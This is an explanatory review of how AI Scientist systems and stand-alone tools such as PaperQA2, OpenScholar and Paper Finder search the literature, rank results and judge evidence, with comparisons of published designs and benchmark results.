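# Literature search in AI Scientist systems: writing queries and judging the evidence found

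## What an AI Scientist is and why it would need to search the literature

An AI Scientist system is an AI agent, or a team of agents, built to carry out several stages of research itself, such as forming ideas, running experiments and writing up results. Most of today's systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. A model becomes an agent once software connects it to tools, such as a search engine or a computer that can run code, and lets it work in a loop where it picks an action, reads the outcome and picks the next action.

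The idea of an AI Scientist predates language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to Adam, a robot built in the 2000s to study yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose physical experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King reserves the term "AI Scientist" for machines that carry out this whole cycle, and calls a program that searches papers, writes code and drafts a report an "agentic scientific system". Few others use the term so strictly, and many systems called AI Scientists work entirely on a computer.

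King also grades autonomy from 0 to 5, and the scale suggests why a system's reading matters more as people help less. At level 1, a system may retrieve papers while a person frames the question and interprets them. At level 4, the system forms its own questions within a broad field and draws the conclusions. People step in only at agreed review points, so a bad search can affect much of the later work before anyone notices.

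Surveys of AI Scientists treat work with the literature as the starting point for automated research. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) divides the process into six stages: literature review, idea generation, experimental preparation, experimental execution, scientific writing and generation of the full paper. *How Far Are AI Scientists from Changing the World?* (Xie, Weng and colleagues, 2025) makes "knowledge acquisition" (finding, reviewing and understanding papers) the lowest of four levels of capability, below idea generation, testing and self-improvement. Yet among the published systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded from the full text of their papers, fewer automate literature review (thirteen) than execute experiments (seventeen) or analyse results (eighteen).

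### What each stage needs from the literature

Even choosing a research problem depends on earlier work, often from other subject areas. For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 researchers who had led 207 recent computer-science papers which earlier papers had helped their projects forward, or could have. Nearly half of the papers they credited (49.5%) came from outside the project's subject area. When the question approached the project from one specific subfield, the finished paper had not cited 43.6% of the papers the researcher credited. These judgements were made in hindsight and chosen from software-generated lists, but they suggest that researchers miss a lot of work that would have helped them. In the classic case, from 1986, Don Swanson connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, through separate papers on blood viscosity, although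 no publication had linked the two.

An AI Scientist also needs to check whether somebody has already done what it proposes. *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, lists this check among the main reasons scientists search the literature. The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, looks up its own ideas and discards those too close to existing work, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues examined, only nine reported any method for verifying novelty, though this figure is rough because two coders agreed on that item only 60% of the time. Even when a system does check, "new" can only mean absent from whatever the searcher could read at the time, as Gusev and Bernal Neira point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

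To test a hypothesis, researchers need things such as a dataset, a control condition or a laboratory protocol, which they usually borrow from earlier work. In the *ScholarCatalyst* study, a technique to adapt was among the contributions that authors credited most often. A-Lab, a robotic system for making inorganic materials, combined computational predictions with knowledge extracted from published papers. King counts reliable extraction of protocols among the first things AI Scientists still need.

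To interpret a result, an AI Scientist has to compare it with earlier ones. If an experiment gives an effect twice the size of any on record, the system may have discovered something, its instrument may be faulty, or the earlier studies may have used a different dose. Robin, a biology system, uses literature search agents and data analysis agents together to interpret results and update its hypotheses. The reliability of the earlier studies matters a great deal, because a system could discard its own sound result if it conflicts with a flawed paper.

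Last, a paper has to cite its sources. Early chat models, writing from memory, often invented references. Systems that retrieve the papers they cite now rarely do this. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that found no invented references among the 1,814 in 49 papers written by one 2026 system. The audit shows that the cited papers exist, but it is harder to establish whether each one supports the sentence that cites it.

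### How a machine searches

Retrieval means finding the documents in a large collection that are most likely to answer a query. Keyword retrieval ranks documents by the query words they contain, giving rare words more weight; the standard formula is BM25. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A keyword search for "heart attack" can miss a paper that uses only the term "myocardial infarction", which a dense search will probably find. Keyword search may work better for an exact gene name, since the name itself is the best clue. Many systems run both and then use a slower, more accurate model to reorder the best candidates.

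Either method ranks the collection once, whereas a search agent can search it repeatedly. The agent is a language model that alternates between reasoning, sending queries to a search tool and reading the results. *PaperSearchQA* (Burgess et al., 2026) uses a typical arrangement, in which the model writes its reasoning as ordinary text. When the model writes a query between two agreed markers, the surrounding software pauses it, runs the search, adds the top few documents to the text and lets it continue. The model can then answer or search again with better words, but it cannot consider a paper that none of its queries has returned.

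Recall and precision measure how well a search has gone. Suppose 40 papers are relevant to a question, and a search returns 60 papers, including 24 of the relevant ones. Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds, here 24 out of 40, or 60%. Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant, here 24 out of 60, or 40%. The searcher has to sort through 36 irrelevant papers and misses 16 relevant ones. Adding synonyms to the query might return 200 papers, 36 of them relevant, which would raise recall to 90% but lower precision to 18%.

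Low precision is easy to notice because the irrelevant papers appear in the results, but low recall can't be detected from the results alone. The 60 papers give no sign of the missing 16, so measuring recall requires an independent list of the relevant papers that exist. Compiling that list is most of the work in testing a search system. How much a missed paper matters depends on the purpose of the search. One sound source is enough to establish which gene is mutated in childhood retinoblastoma (RB1), but a single overlooked paper can disprove a claim of novelty.

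### The prediction and the four claims inside it

*PaperSearchQA*, published in January 2026, reports an experiment in training small models to answer biomedical questions by searching abstracts. In the introduction, Burgess and colleagues expect that complex agent systems for research "will include modules for searching scientific literature and knowledge bases" (structured stores of facts, such as a protein database). They write that these modules "will require specialist domain understanding to properly perform query formulation", to reason about what they retrieve, and "to evaluate the quality of the retrieved information".

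Suppose an AI Scientist needs to find out whether a drug prevents strokes. Query formulation means turning that question into search terms, operators and filters, and revising them after seeing the results. This is easier if the system knows that older trials used the drug's code number and newer ones its trade name. Reasoning about the results means recognising that a trial in people who have already had a stroke addresses a different question from a trial in healthy adults. Evaluating quality means giving a small trial without a control group less weight than a large randomised one, and noticing when five papers all report on the same patients.

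In practice these skills are hard to pull apart. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inspire*, give agents an open research problem with the eventual solution removed and ask for the earlier papers that would help. An agent in that position has to guess what kind of paper it wants. Write $q_t(z)$ for its belief, at step $t$, that papers of kind $z$ hold the key. Leaving out the terms for the problem and the search history, the value it puts on a paper $d$ is the average relevance under that belief:

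$$u_t(d) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_t}[\,r(d \mid z)\,]$$

The agent also uses the same $q_t$ to write its next query, and updates $q_t$ after each paper it reads. So an agent with the wrong guess searches in the wrong place, and may reject the right paper even if it finds that paper by chance.

A final score cannot show which of these happened, so Ding, Shi and colleagues log whether a useful paper appeared in the results, whether the agent kept it, and where the agent ranked it. Claude Opus 5, the best model they tested, included 21.5% of the labelled papers in its list of ten. Across the models, the largest loss was of papers that no query returned. The 21.5% probably understates how useful the lists were, because the labels come from the references of one later paper, so a list that pointed to a different good solution would score nothing.

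Burgess and colleagues' prediction contains four claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

**Research systems need to search.** This is the most modest of the four claims and the simplest to test. Researchers can run the same system on the same problems with and without its search tool, then compare the research it produces. An experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed is called an ablation. Tests of question answering with and without search also provide evidence, but it is less direct because answering a question is a small part of doing research.

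**Search will be a distinct module.** King describes an AI Scientist as a "federation of interacting modules", one of which is a literature interface for retrieval, reading, extraction and citation checking. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a working example with a separate literature agent. The agent takes a research question, a choice of fast or deep mode and a list of permitted databases, then writes queries in the syntax of each of seven sources, from PubMed to a registry of clinical trials. These examples show what builders choose, but they may choose modules out of habit. Testing whether a separate module is useful would require giving the same model the same papers and the same budget, once with the module and once with a plain search box.

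**The module needs specialist knowledge.** This is the most interesting part of the prediction, but it can be read in two ways. A general model may have learned a great deal of biochemistry in training. If it searches well for that reason, the prediction is true as worded, but nobody needs to build anything special. The second reading, which has practical consequences, is that somebody must add the knowledge through further training, written instructions or dedicated tools. Researchers could test this by using the same search engine throughout, varying what the searcher knows, and comparing its queries and quality ratings with those of experts.

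In the conclusion of *PaperSearchQA*, Burgess and colleagues call reinforcement learning "an essential approach" to teaching models these skills. That looks too strong, because Ding, Shi and colleagues roughly doubled an open model's ranking score without it, by having the model imitate worked examples of good searches. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a question many times, an automatic check marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. So far, RLVR only works with answers that a program can mark. *PaperSearchQA* kept to questions with one short answer that a single abstract could supply, and left conflicting evidence and the reliability of sources to future work. Its experiment therefore provides some evidence about writing queries but almost none about judging quality. A test of the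 claim would start from one base model and compare RLVR with other kinds of training and with careful prompting, on all three skills.

### Two rival expectations

Many people who build with these models expect that a strong general agent with ordinary search tools will be enough. Gusev and Bernal Neira reached this view after building several generations of their own research tools in 2026. They then abandoned the tools and gave off-the-shelf coding agents, mostly running Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, a statement of scope, a folder of papers, permission to look for more and an instruction not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers in five theoretical fields. They concluded that the structure in their earlier tools had been "mostly in the way".

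*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which describes a literature service for agents in the life sciences, reports that a well-tuned keyword engine matches or beats dense retrieval on scientific benchmarks when a capable model sends it several queries. If so, a more capable model can make up for a simpler search engine. Kim and colleagues also found that an agent's recall rises with the general ability of its underlying model.

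The swarm experiment is only limited evidence against the prediction. It had no comparison group, and the researchers have reviewed only part of the output, though they found no major scientific error in that part. It also kept more search machinery than the summary suggests, amounting to a simple literature module. Agents usually began by building a local collection of papers with a reusable set of instructions, and in at least one later run a separate agent only added newly found papers to it. The choice of fields also matters. In optimisation theory a proof or a computation can often settle whether a claim is right, so judging the quality of other people's evidence is less important than it would be in medicine. General ability has also not solved the problem of finding papers. In tests by Kim and colleagues, agents built on Claude Fable 5.1 still missed about half of the papers that authors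 credited when allowed a list of twenty, even though the finished projects may have been in the model's training data.

The other rival expectation is that models will simply know the literature. *PaperSearchQA* offers some support. When prompted to reason step by step without searching, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) answered 20.3% of the test questions, and one with 7 billion answered 29.7%. Trained searching added about the same amount to each, roughly 20 points on average. Burgess and colleagues infer that the larger model did better because it had stored more knowledge, not because it searched more skilfully. Both models are tiny by current standards, so on that reasoning a frontier model should need to look up far less.

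In a test closer to research, Kim and colleagues asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to name helpful earlier papers from memory, giving it the title and abstract of the finished project as a hint. For a project's central question, its list of twenty included 31% of the credited papers, compared with 39% when it searched a collection without the hint. For the narrower subfield questions, the figures were 24% and 47%. Memory did surprisingly well on the central question but fell well behind search on the subfield questions, where the useful papers are often ones that the project's own author never cited. A model's memory also contains nothing published after its training ended.

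A model's stored knowledge of a field can help it write better queries, so stored knowledge and search only partly compete. The agents that Burgess and colleagues trained often reasoned from memory before searching, and when they already had an answer, they stated it and then searched to verify it. Burgess and colleagues think that more sophisticated systems should search only when they are unsure. That is sensible for looking up a fact, but it will not work for a novelty check, because a model cannot use memory alone to distinguish an unpublished idea from a published one it has never encountered.

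## How published AI Scientist systems search the literature

This section compares six AI Scientist systems, based on the technical papers that describe them. The systems work in machine learning, neighbouring computational fields and biology. All six use a language model for at least part of the search. They differ more in how they choose among the results, and only one has a separate step in which a model judges whether a retrieved source is reliable.

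### Checking ideas and adding citations

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners developed the AI Scientist. One of three machine-learning manuscripts it submitted to a conference workshop scored above the average acceptance threshold, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the system searches the literature at two points.

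The first search is the novelty check, which removes ideas too close to published work. The model runs up to ten rounds of queries on Semantic Scholar, a free index of academic papers, and can reword each query after seeing earlier results. It also has web access. A later version, which starts without human-written code, searches while still forming an idea, so it can also use the results to improve the proposal.

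The second search comes after the experiments, when the system writes the paper. Over as many as 20 rounds, it queries Semantic Scholar and compares the results with its draft. For each paper it might cite, it writes a short justification, which guides how the text uses that paper. The model has to explain why a source belongs in the manuscript, but not assess whether the source's findings are sound. The system's developers still list inaccurate citations among its common failures. A paper found at this stage can improve the discussion but comes too late to change the experiment.

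Its successor, described in *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), gives each stage of a project to coding agents and handles citations more strictly. It plans its references before and after drafting the paper. For each query it fetches up to 25 candidates and ranks them by citation count, and it aims for a bibliography of 8 to 15 references. The writing agent can cite only entries that the search has returned, which guards against invented references but not misused ones. A separate audit agent compares the manuscript with the system's own data to look for overclaiming.

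In the Agentic Scientist, the agent that proposes hypotheses receives the task, a history of earlier attempts and the conclusions of agents working in parallel. Researchers can also supply papers or code as background, so the person who sets the task may do much of the reading that shapes an idea.

Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes biomedical hypotheses for people to test, relies more on searching while it forms ideas. In Google's 2025 report on the system, one agent repeatedly searches the web and reads articles to generate hypotheses. Another agent reviews each hypothesis quickly without searching, then searches to check more fully whether it is correct and new. A model ranks the surviving hypotheses by comparing them in pairs and choosing a winner each time. The report describes no comparable ranking of the papers behind them.

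The biology system from *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, whose software is called BioAgents, has the most detailed novelty check. It breaks a research question into four parts: the intervention, the biological target, the outcome measured and the organism. It then lists synonyms for each part and forms queries by pairing each name for the intervention with each name for the target. For example, if the question is whether rapamycin slows hearing loss in mice, two names for the drug (rapamycin and sirolimus) and four terms for hearing loss would give eight queries. The system also searches a local store of papers by meaning, in case a relevant one uses unusual wording.

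Next, BioAgents labels each paper by whether the intervention and the target both appear in its title or abstract. For the strongest candidates, it searches the full text, if it has a copy, for sentences containing both. Finally, it classifies the proposed study as identical to earlier work, narrower than it, broader than it, a near miss, or novel.

The four-part template is specialist knowledge that the builders wrote into the system. It suits experimental biology, where most hypotheses name something to change and something to measure, but it would fit a new theorem poorly. Even with the template, a text search can treat closely related work as unrelated, because laboratory papers may describe a drug's mechanism in biochemical terms while trial reports describe its effect on patients. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* therefore advises users to treat the verdicts as probabilities. Similar novelty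 checks have labelled published ideas as new.

### Gathering evidence to work from

BioAgents sends broader questions to its literature agent. The agent searches seven sources, including PubMed, the trial registry, general indexes such as Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and the protein database UniProt. A search usually returns several hundred candidates. A small neural network shortens the list by comparing each abstract with the question, and a language model then scores the remaining papers for relevance and explains its scores. This leaves 15 to 25 papers.

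Fast mode then works from titles, abstracts and citation details, and finishes within seconds. Deep mode takes a minute or two. It downloads full papers where it can, picks out the passages closest to the question, and writes an answer with citations, as the stand-alone systems PaperQA2 and OpenScholar do. It also makes tables that link each claim to its source.

Full-text reading depends on access, which varies widely between fields. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* cites estimates that about half of new papers are free to read, with more than 80% in astronomy and less than 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. In a field with little open access, the system could rank the right paper first and still be able to read only its abstract.

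*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that processes much of its literature in advance. It is built around an "evidence graph", a network of facts extracted from the full text of nearly 50,000 computer-science papers. For each paper, a model records the proposed method, its components and limitations, the rival methods it was compared with and the datasets used. Records of problems, innovations and limitations include a direct quotation, so a later step can check them against the original wording. If two papers compare their methods with the same rival but call it by different names, the graph uses Semantic Scholar's identifiers to link both papers to a single point. The graph has about 385,000 points and 1.15 million links.

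Given a topic, XCIENTIST takes its first papers from the graph, with Semantic Scholar as a fallback. It then follows citations in both directions for a limited number of steps. It removes weak matches with a quick comparison of titles and abstracts, and a model checks the rest for relevance. The system then uses the full text of each remaining paper to record its findings, assumptions and limitations.

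Following citations lets the system find papers whose unfamiliar vocabulary may never match a query. The system also uses the comparisons and datasets recorded in the graph to choose its own baselines and test conditions. Wang and colleagues parse full papers because abstracts rarely contain these details.

CytoCoScientist, a biology system described by Huo, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *CytoCoScientist*, can return to the literature at any point in a project. It sends complementary queries to several scholarly sources, merges duplicate records and screens the candidates. It then splits the full texts into passages and searches them by both meaning and keywords. To combine the two rankings, it uses a method called reciprocal rank fusion, which in its standard form gives each passage $d$ the score

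$$s(d) = \frac{1}{k + r_{\text{dense}}(d)} + \frac{1}{k + r_{\text{keyword}}(d)}$$

where each $r$ is the passage's position in one of the rankings and $k$ is a constant, often 60. A passage in fifth place on both lists scores $2/65$, or about 0.031. One in first place on one list and thirtieth on the other scores $1/61 + 1/90$, or about 0.028, so it ranks lower. The method favours passages that do reasonably well in both searches. It also avoids comparing the raw scores of the two search engines, which use different scales.

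### Judging what the search returns

Most of the ranking steps so far measure relevance, so a trial with a serious design flaw can still score highly if it is on topic.

CytoCoScientist does the most to judge the evidence it finds. Its first screen removes retracted articles and separates papers that directly test the relationship in question from those that only supply background. The system labels papers for which it has only the abstract, so that later steps do not treat them as fully read.

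In a second review, the model considers the retrieved passages together. It assesses how reliable and relevant each source is, and sorts the evidence into direct support, partial support, conflicting findings and missing coverage. It doesn't count repeated passages, or review articles that restate an earlier result, as independent confirmation. If one experiment appears in its original paper and in three later review articles, the system should treat it as one piece of evidence.

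The system uses the findings of this review to decide what to do next. If studies disagree, the main agent looks for differences in their methods. If evidence is missing, it can search again, run its own analysis, propose an experiment or narrow its claim. This comes close to the skill that Burgess and colleagues predicted, but much depends on the model's own judgement. Huo and colleagues describe no checklist or scale for rating reliability, whereas a systematic reviewer would ask set questions, such as how a trial assigned patients to treatments and how many dropped out.

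In its semi-autonomous mode, BioAgents pauses for a person to judge the evidence when findings contradict each other in a way that affects the main hypothesis, or when the same evidence supports competing conclusions. Its fully autonomous mode skips these pauses and can run for up to 20 cycles by default. XCIENTIST records the limitations that authors admit, which is useful but incomplete, since authors may not notice or mention the most serious problems with their own work.

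Several systems instead use citation counts, at least partly. The Agentic Scientist ranks its candidates by citation count. XCIENTIST stores each paper's venue and citation information partly as a "reliability signal" for later filtering. Asta Paper Finder, an agent from the Allen Institute for AI, bases its final ranking on relevance, citation count and publication date, according to *AstaBench* (2025). CytoCoScientist treats venue and citations only as additional context.

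Citation counts are attractive because they are easy to obtain and work in every field. They carry some information because they measure how much attention a paper has received, but attention builds up over time and can include criticism. Suppose a method published in 2021 has 900 citations, and a careful 2026 study with four citations shows that the method's advantage disappears under fair testing. A search ranked by citations would place the original paper far above the correction. Boosting newer papers would help careless ones as much as the correction.

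The systems examine their own results far more closely than the papers they retrieve. The AI Scientist scores its manuscripts for soundness using five automated reviews and a sixth that combines them. CytoCoScientist rejects an analysis that wrongly treats cells from one patient as independent samples, even if the analysis scores well. Published studies can make the same mistake, so this test would also be useful on retrieved papers, but it would be harder to apply because the system often has only the text of those papers, without the code and data.

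### The six designs compared

| System | Who writes the queries | Where it searches | How it selects results | What it reads | Does it judge study quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | A model, revising over up to 10 rounds for novelty and 20 for citations | Semantic Scholar, web | Similarity to the idea; written reason for each citation | Search results; depth not stated | No separate step |
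| The Agentic Scientist | A planning step before and after drafting | Bibliographic search | Citation count | Candidate references; depth not stated | Citations stand in for it |
| AI co-scientist | The agents that generate and review hypotheses | Web | No ranking of papers described | Articles found online | Reviews its own hypotheses |
| BioAgents | A model, in each database's syntax; a template for novelty | Seven sources | Similarity, then a model's relevance score | Abstracts, or open full texts in deep mode | Mostly relevance; people can settle conflicts |
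| XCIENTIST | Starts from a topic and follows citations | Its own graph, then Semantic Scholar | Similarity, then a model's relevance check | Full texts | Authors' stated limitations; venue and citations |
| CytoCoScientist | Agents, using complementary queries | Several scholarly sources, web | Screening, then combined keyword and dense ranking | Full texts where accessible | Yes, by a model without a stated checklist |

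The comparison partly supports Burgess and colleagues' prediction. Query planning is already common. The two Sakana systems use fairly general searches, whereas BioAgents adds a biological template and instructions for individual databases, which suggests some builders do not expect a model's general knowledge to be enough. Explicit appraisal of study quality is much rarer, so that part of the prediction still applies mostly to future systems.

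Surveys suggest that these six systems use the literature more than most. At least four of them check whether an idea is new, whereas Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues found no such check reported for most of the runnable systems they examined. Wang and colleagues compared the designs of nine systems, including their own. They judged that organised knowledge from the literature was not central to three, and that checking the limits of a system's claims was not central to seven. These ratings come from the builders of a competing system, but they are consistent with the independent survey.

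The amount of reading also varies widely. Kosmos, a commercial system from Edison Scientific, analyses an average of 1,500 papers in a run of up to 12 hours, according to *Rethinking the AI Scientist*. The Agentic Scientist has a target of only 8 to 15 references. The two figures measure different things, since a system may read many papers that it never cites, but they show how little agreement there is about how much searching a research project needs.

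### What the designs leave untested

BioAgents has a detailed design, but only its data-analysis agent was benchmarked. That agent answered 48.8% of open-ended questions correctly on BixBench, a test of computational biology. The score does not show whether the literature agent or the novelty check works.

It is also hard to tell from a whole system's results how much its literature search helped. CytoCoScientist developed a method for cleaning up noisy gene-activity data, and the method had 4.7% less error than the best baseline. The system consulted the literature, but the improvement could have come mainly from testing 63 candidate programs against a score. The AI Scientist's papers receive higher scores from its automated reviewer when the system uses newer models or more computing power. This shows that the system as a whole is improving, but it doesn't measure the searches separately.

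Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how well these systems use what they read. They audited claims that four systems made about earlier work during three computational projects, checking whether each cited source supported the claim. Of XCIENTIST's 103 claims, one conflicted with its source and the auditors could not verify 12. The other three systems, including the later version of The AI Scientist, made 59 claims in total, of which six conflicted with their sources and 34 could not be verified.

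The gap is large, but most of it comes from missing records. When Wang and colleagues had a model with web access recheck all the unverifiable claims in the audit, including those about code and experiments, it found support for 135 of 198. They did not test XCIENTIST without its evidence graph, so the graph's contribution is unknown. The audit checks whether a system reports its sources accurately but does not appraise the evidence in them, so a system that accurately repeats the conclusion of a badly flawed study would pass.

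## Stand-alone literature-search systems and how they work

An AI Scientist does not need its own search code if it can call a system built by someone else. Burgess and colleagues point to growing interest in AI search, citing systems that search papers and answer questions from them. Two of the best known, PaperQA2 and OpenScholar, date from 2024 and give a person an answer with references. Several newer systems return papers, sections or single sentences for another agent to use.

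### PaperQA2

PaperQA2 comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an agent with four tools, which search for papers, gather evidence from them, follow citations and write the answer. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the paper's tests, selects which tool to use next.

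Suppose a biologist asks how much caffeine extends the life of yeast cells. The agent first writes a keyword query, perhaps "caffeine yeast lifespan" with a range of years, and sends it to a service such as Semantic Scholar. By default, the agent takes 12 candidate papers, skips those whose full text it cannot get, and splits the rest into overlapping chunks of roughly 1,700 words.

The evidence tool compares each chunk with the question, using vectors that combine meaning and keywords, and keeps the closest 30. A language model then reads each of these chunks separately, alongside the question. It writes a short summary of anything in the chunk that might help answer the question, and scores the chunk's relevance out of ten. If a chunk about yeast growth mentions lifespan in only one sentence, the summary can keep that sentence and drop the rest. The summaries are less than a fifth the length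 of the original chunks, so the system can consider much more text for each question.

The answering model receives the best 5 to 15 summaries instead of the papers themselves. Its instructions are to give a source for each part of the answer, cite only the material provided, and decline to answer if the evidence is insufficient.

Before answering, the agent can go back and search with different words, look for evidence using another phrase, or follow citations from the most useful papers. The citation tool starts from papers with a summary that scored at least eight. It looks at what they cite and what cites them, and keeps a paper only if it is linked to enough of the starting papers. With $n$ starting papers, the default threshold is

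$$\theta = \lceil n/3 \rceil$$

In one example from Skarlinski and colleagues, there were six starting papers, so an earlier paper had to appear in at least two of their reference lists to be considered. One earlier paper appeared in four of the lists, five appeared in three, 29 appeared in two and 428 appeared in only one. The tool dropped the 428. It had room for 12 papers, so it took the six that appeared in three or more lists and the six most cited of the 29. This keeps the reading manageable, but it favours work that is already well known in a field over an unfamiliar paper that only one starting paper cites.

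Letting the agent return to earlier steps seems to help. When Skarlinski and colleagues made the system search, gather evidence and answer in a fixed order, its accuracy fell significantly. Even so, the agent averaged only 1.26 searches per question in its most accurate runs, so most questions took just one. The summaries also helped, but only when a capable model wrote them. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 70B wrote them, the system did worse than with no summaries.

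The main test was LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice biology questions. Experts wrote each question so that the answer appeared in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else. Nine people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science answered subsets of the questions. They had about a week, full internet access and a cash incentive, and the researchers asked them not to use AI.

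PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all questions correctly and the humans 67.7%, a difference well within the noise. Of the questions each side chose to answer, PaperQA2 got 85.2% right and the humans 73.8%. (Skarlinski and colleagues call this second figure "precision", but it differs from the precision of a search.) So PaperQA2 gave about as many right answers as the humans but roughly half as many wrong ones, because it declined to answer more often. Declining is useful in a module, since a research system can act on "not found" more safely than on a wrong number.

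Skarlinski and colleagues also used PaperQA2 to build ContraCrow, which looks for disagreements in the literature. It extracts the claims from a paper, searches for evidence against each one and rates the conflict on an 11-point scale. In 93 biology papers it found an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper, and experts who saw its reasoning agreed with 70% of the contradictions they checked. In a harder test, experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing ContraCrow's reasoning. They agreed with one another on about 76% of claims but with ContraCrow on only 60%, apparently because it was overconfident. Finding a contradiction also does not establish which of the two papers is right.

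These results are more than two years old and come from models several generations behind current ones. FutureHouse has since built the literature agents of the biology system Robin on PaperQA2.

### OpenScholar

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers, which the researchers split in advance into about 235 million passages of 250 words for dense retrieval. General retrieval models often do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, so the researchers gave theirs extra training on scientific papers.

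For the question about caffeine and yeast, the trained retriever fetches the 100 passages closest in meaning to it. A language model also writes keywords for Semantic Scholar, which returns the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. A web search restricted to academic sites adds ten more results.

A second network, the reranker, then takes the question and each passage together as input, so it can distinguish a passage about caffeine extending life from one that merely contains the words "caffeine" and "life". To train it, Asai and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score passages from 1 to 5 for relevance to invented questions. The reranker is therefore specialised for scientific text, but its standard of relevance comes from a general model. OpenScholar adjusts the scores for citation counts and allows at most three passages from any one paper.

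The model drafts an answer and then writes up to three comments on it. For example, it might comment that the answer covers baker's yeast but leaves out other species. If a comment is about missing material, the model writes a new query, retrieves more passages and revises the answer. Finally, it checks that the retrieved passages support each claim that needs a citation, and adds a reference where one is missing.

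Asai and colleagues also used this process to produce training examples for OpenScholar-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. They wanted it to learn to write good answers with fewer rounds of revision.

OpenScholar introduces ScholarQABench, a test set of 2,967 questions from computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote 208 long answers for comparison, spending about an hour on each. OpenScholar-8B scored 5% higher than GPT-4o on correctness. GPT-4o without retrieval invented citations in 78 to 90% of cases.

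Sixteen scientists then compared AI answers with 108 of the expert-written ones. They preferred OpenScholar-8B 51% of the time and OpenScholar running on GPT-4o 70%. They preferred GPT-4o alone only about 32% of the time, mostly because its answers covered too little. Retrieval clearly helped, but the scientists compared whole answers, and readers may prefer a fuller answer even if it relies on weak studies.

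*Nature* published the OpenScholar work in 2026, by which time newer models had overtaken its scores. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports results on the biomedical and neuroscience parts of ScholarQABench using a measure called citation F1. If $R$ is the share of statements needing support that have it, and $P$ is the share of citations that are relevant and necessary, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The largest version of OpenScholar scored 55.9 on biomedicine and 63.1 on neuroscience, and PaperQA2 scored 56.7 and 56.0. GLM-5, a 2026 model, scored 67.0 and 68.5 with one prompt and an ordinary BM25 search of OpenScholar's collection, without the trained retriever, reranker or self-feedback loop. A stronger general model can therefore more than make up for losing those parts. The comparison doesn't show that they had no value, because GLM-5 is about ten times the size of the largest OpenScholar model.

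### Ai2's Paper Finder

Paper Finder, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), returns a list of papers instead of an answer. It is a scaffold, meaning that fixed code and prompts around a model set the order of the model's steps.

Paper Finder first uses a language model to turn the request into a structured form, which separates the subject from conditions such as author, journal or date range and records whether the user wants recent or influential work. The code then picks one of several workflows. A request for "the original BERT paper" calls for one known item, and a request for everything an author published since 2023 is a database lookup. A request for ways to detect faulty sensors without labelled data needs a much broader search, in which Paper Finder tries several queries, follows citations and has a model judge whether each candidate meets the description.

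In PaperQA2, the model chooses each step as it goes, whereas Paper Finder determines most of its steps at the start, when it classifies the request. This makes Paper Finder cheaper and more predictable, and avoids running a long search for a simple lookup. The risk is that it misclassifies a request and follows the wrong steps. Ai2 tests paper finding with 267 computer-science requests in *AstaBench*, its suite of research tasks.

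Another Ai2 system, Theorizer, already uses Paper Finder as a module. Theorizer reads the literature on a topic and proposes general laws that might explain the findings. It rewrites its question as a search request and sends that request to Paper Finder (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026, *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*).

Paper Finder handles one step of Theorizer's process, and Theorizer does the rest itself. It finds open-access copies of the papers through Semantic Scholar, converts them to text and, if it has fewer than 100 papers, adds the most relevant ones from their reference lists. It then designs a form for the topic, with fields such as the method tested and the size of the improvement, and has an inexpensive model fill in the form for each paper. Another model writes the theories from the completed forms.

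### Interfaces built for agents

Most scientific databases were made for people, who can read charts and click through menus. In *MCPmed*, Flotho, Diks and colleagues (2025) argue that this limits what language models can read from biology websites. They propose adding the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to these sites. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) describes MCP as a standardised way to connect models to outside resources such as databases. With MCP, a developer can offer the same search tool to many agents.

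Large providers have begun to do this. In August 2026, Digital Science opened its Dimensions database of more than 430 million research records to companies' AI agents (Ellis, 2026, *Digital Science connects AI agents to world-leading research data*). The search tools in *AstaBench* also use MCP. An agent can use them to search for papers, look up citations or search for passages within chosen papers. The tools can also hide everything published after a given date, so that a test remains fair as new papers appear.

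*DeepXiv-SDK* (Qian, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is an interface that helps agents read only what they need. It covers nearly three million papers from the preprint server arXiv, converted into a standard format. An agent first requests a header, which gives the title, abstract and list of sections, with a short summary and a length for each section. It can then request one section, or the full text if it needs to verify something. In one example, the full paper is 23,311 tokens (words or parts of words) long and the introduction is 1,661, about 7% of the total.

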